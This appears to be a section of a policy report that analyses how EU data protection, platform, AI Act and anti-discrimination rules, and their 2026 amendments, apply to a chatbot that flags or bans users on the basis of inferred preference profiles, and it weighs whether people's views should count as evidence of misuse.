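| Rule | Does it cover a chatbot that flags users? | Changes by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR on automated decisions | Yes, if the effects on the user are serious enough | Under negotiation |
| GDPR on sensitive data | Yes, if a profile reveals a trait such as religion | Under negotiation |
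| Digital Services Act on reasons and complaints | Unsettled for private conversations | None found in these rules |
| AI Act on predicting crime | Possibly, depending on the purpose | Other parts of the Act amended in June |
| Indirect discrimination | Depends on the trait and the country | None found |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

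Losing an assistant that writes rhyming couplets might not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but losing one's income is different. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud, after finding that human involvement in the process was little more than symbolic. The EU's Court of Justice ruled the same year that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. That case involved one company passing a score to another, so the ruling may not apply to a company's own reviewers. But adding a reviewer who approves everything is unlikely to take a ban outside Article 22.

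The article states a right not to be subject to such decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it to say when companies may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop it.

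The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of its position, restates the right. It also says that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make automated bans easier to defend. But it says a company should use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. That could be a reason not to score someone's whole preference profile when checking their requests would work as well.

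These changes are not yet law. The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations had to wait for the European Parliament to agree its own position. On 17 November, the German news page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the changes as planned. It also reported a study's warning that the changes would weaken workers' data rights, and noted that Uber drivers had used data requests to defend themselves.

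#### Inferred political and religious views

The GDPR puts stricter limits on data that reveal traits such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to use such data. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the limits also cover information that reveals a trait indirectly, such as a spouse's name, which can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

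This matters for preference profiles because software can predict political views and other sensitive traits from seemingly harmless preferences about style and content, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out. A profile of the believer's choices could therefore be sensitive even if nobody recorded her religion. It is less clear whether a list of 1,024 numbers reveals her religion if nobody has tried to infer it from them.

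The Council of the EU's draft adds an exception for sensitive data that end up in an AI system incidentally. The exception does not cover data that users give to a system already in use, or data that the company needs for its purpose, so it would probably not allow a company to build profiles from the believer's conversations and use them to judge her. The draft refers companies to other rules, including those in the AI Act, for finding and correcting bias.

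#### Reasons and complaints

The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a specific reason when they suspend an account over content that is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The notice must say whether the company used automation. Larger online platforms must also handle complaints for free, and can't leave the decisions entirely to software.

These duties clearly cover social networks. A chatbot that stores private conversations might count as a hosting service, but it doesn't obviously fit the definition of an online platform, which spreads users' content to the public. The believer might therefore have a weaker right to complain about losing her chatbot account than her Instagram account.

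On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation doesn't by itself give banned users a new right to be told why or to appeal.

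Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users, and that the status of its ordinary chat function is unsettled. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study those risks. If this includes data on bans, researchers could compare false positive rates between groups, which outsiders have mostly been unable to do.

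#### Predicting crime from a profile

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Forty letters from forty banks might count as such a fact, but a rare preference in letters does not.

The ban is aimed mainly at policing, but it doesn't exempt chatbots. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it generally doesn't cover companies that profile customers to protect their own business, if any prediction of crime is incidental. An assistant that reported people to the police because of their preference profiles would be much more likely to break the ban than one that used the profiles to order a review queue. The Act's separate ban on social scoring might also apply if a score led to treatment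 out of proportion to what a person had done.

The EU amended the AI Act this year. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the Council's final adoption to 29 June. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* lists several changes, including to staff training and the duties for high-risk systems. The amendments also ban "nudifier" apps. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the law's main provisions as unchanged, and none of these summaries mentions a change to the ban on predicting crime.

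#### Indirect discrimination

Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. A detector could therefore discriminate indirectly even if it has no data on anyone's ethnicity. A rule with this effect can still be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar case in 2015. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district because of tampering there, but much lower elsewhere. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but told the Bulgarian court to consider whether a less harmful measure would work and whether the harm to residents was disproportionate. A company that flagged 30% of a small ethnic group would face the same questions.

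EU law applies this rule to ethnic origin and sex in public services, but it protects religion mainly at work. Some national laws go further, such as Germany's, which covers religion in many everyday contracts. People who share only an unusual taste usually have no such protection.

### Should a person's views count at all?

One view is that a company should never treat someone's opinions or tastes as grounds for suspicion, even if the statistics support it. A person who knows that unusual choices attract attention may stop making them, which harms her even if no one opens her file. She has also done nothing that she could reasonably have avoided. Anyone who thinks freedom of belief is a right that companies may not trade against other benefits will reject the threshold rule here, because it allows everything to be traded in this way.

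Practical problems support the same conclusion. The company can't calculate a likelihood ratio without enough confirmed malicious users, and fraudsters can change their apparent tastes faster than investigators can confirm new cases, so a preference that indicated misuse last year might now be more common among legitimate users.

The opposing view is that ignoring useful evidence also harms innocent people. When reviewers have little time, a good secondary signal can help them find more fraudsters and question fewer honest users. Some preferences also relate directly to the harm, such as repeatedly rejecting drafts that advise the reader to call the bank. People who hold this view can still forbid penalties based on preferences alone and exclude religion and politics from the evidence altogether.

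In practice, people mostly disagree about whether a company can measure how much a preference reveals about misuse, for each group and often enough to notice changes. There seem to be no published measurements from a real AI service of how much rarity in general reveals. A preference that is part of the suspected fraud is easier to defend as evidence, because the company can explain the connection and investigators can test it.

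Preferences can also count in a user's favour. Suppose the conduct software mistakes the believer's deferential letter for an attempt to impersonate an authority. Two years of similar letters would show that this is how she writes. A strict ban on considering preferences would prevent the reviewer from using that history to clear her. But if the company trusts people with a long, consistent history and still checks the same number of accounts, more checks will fall on newcomers, including other believers.
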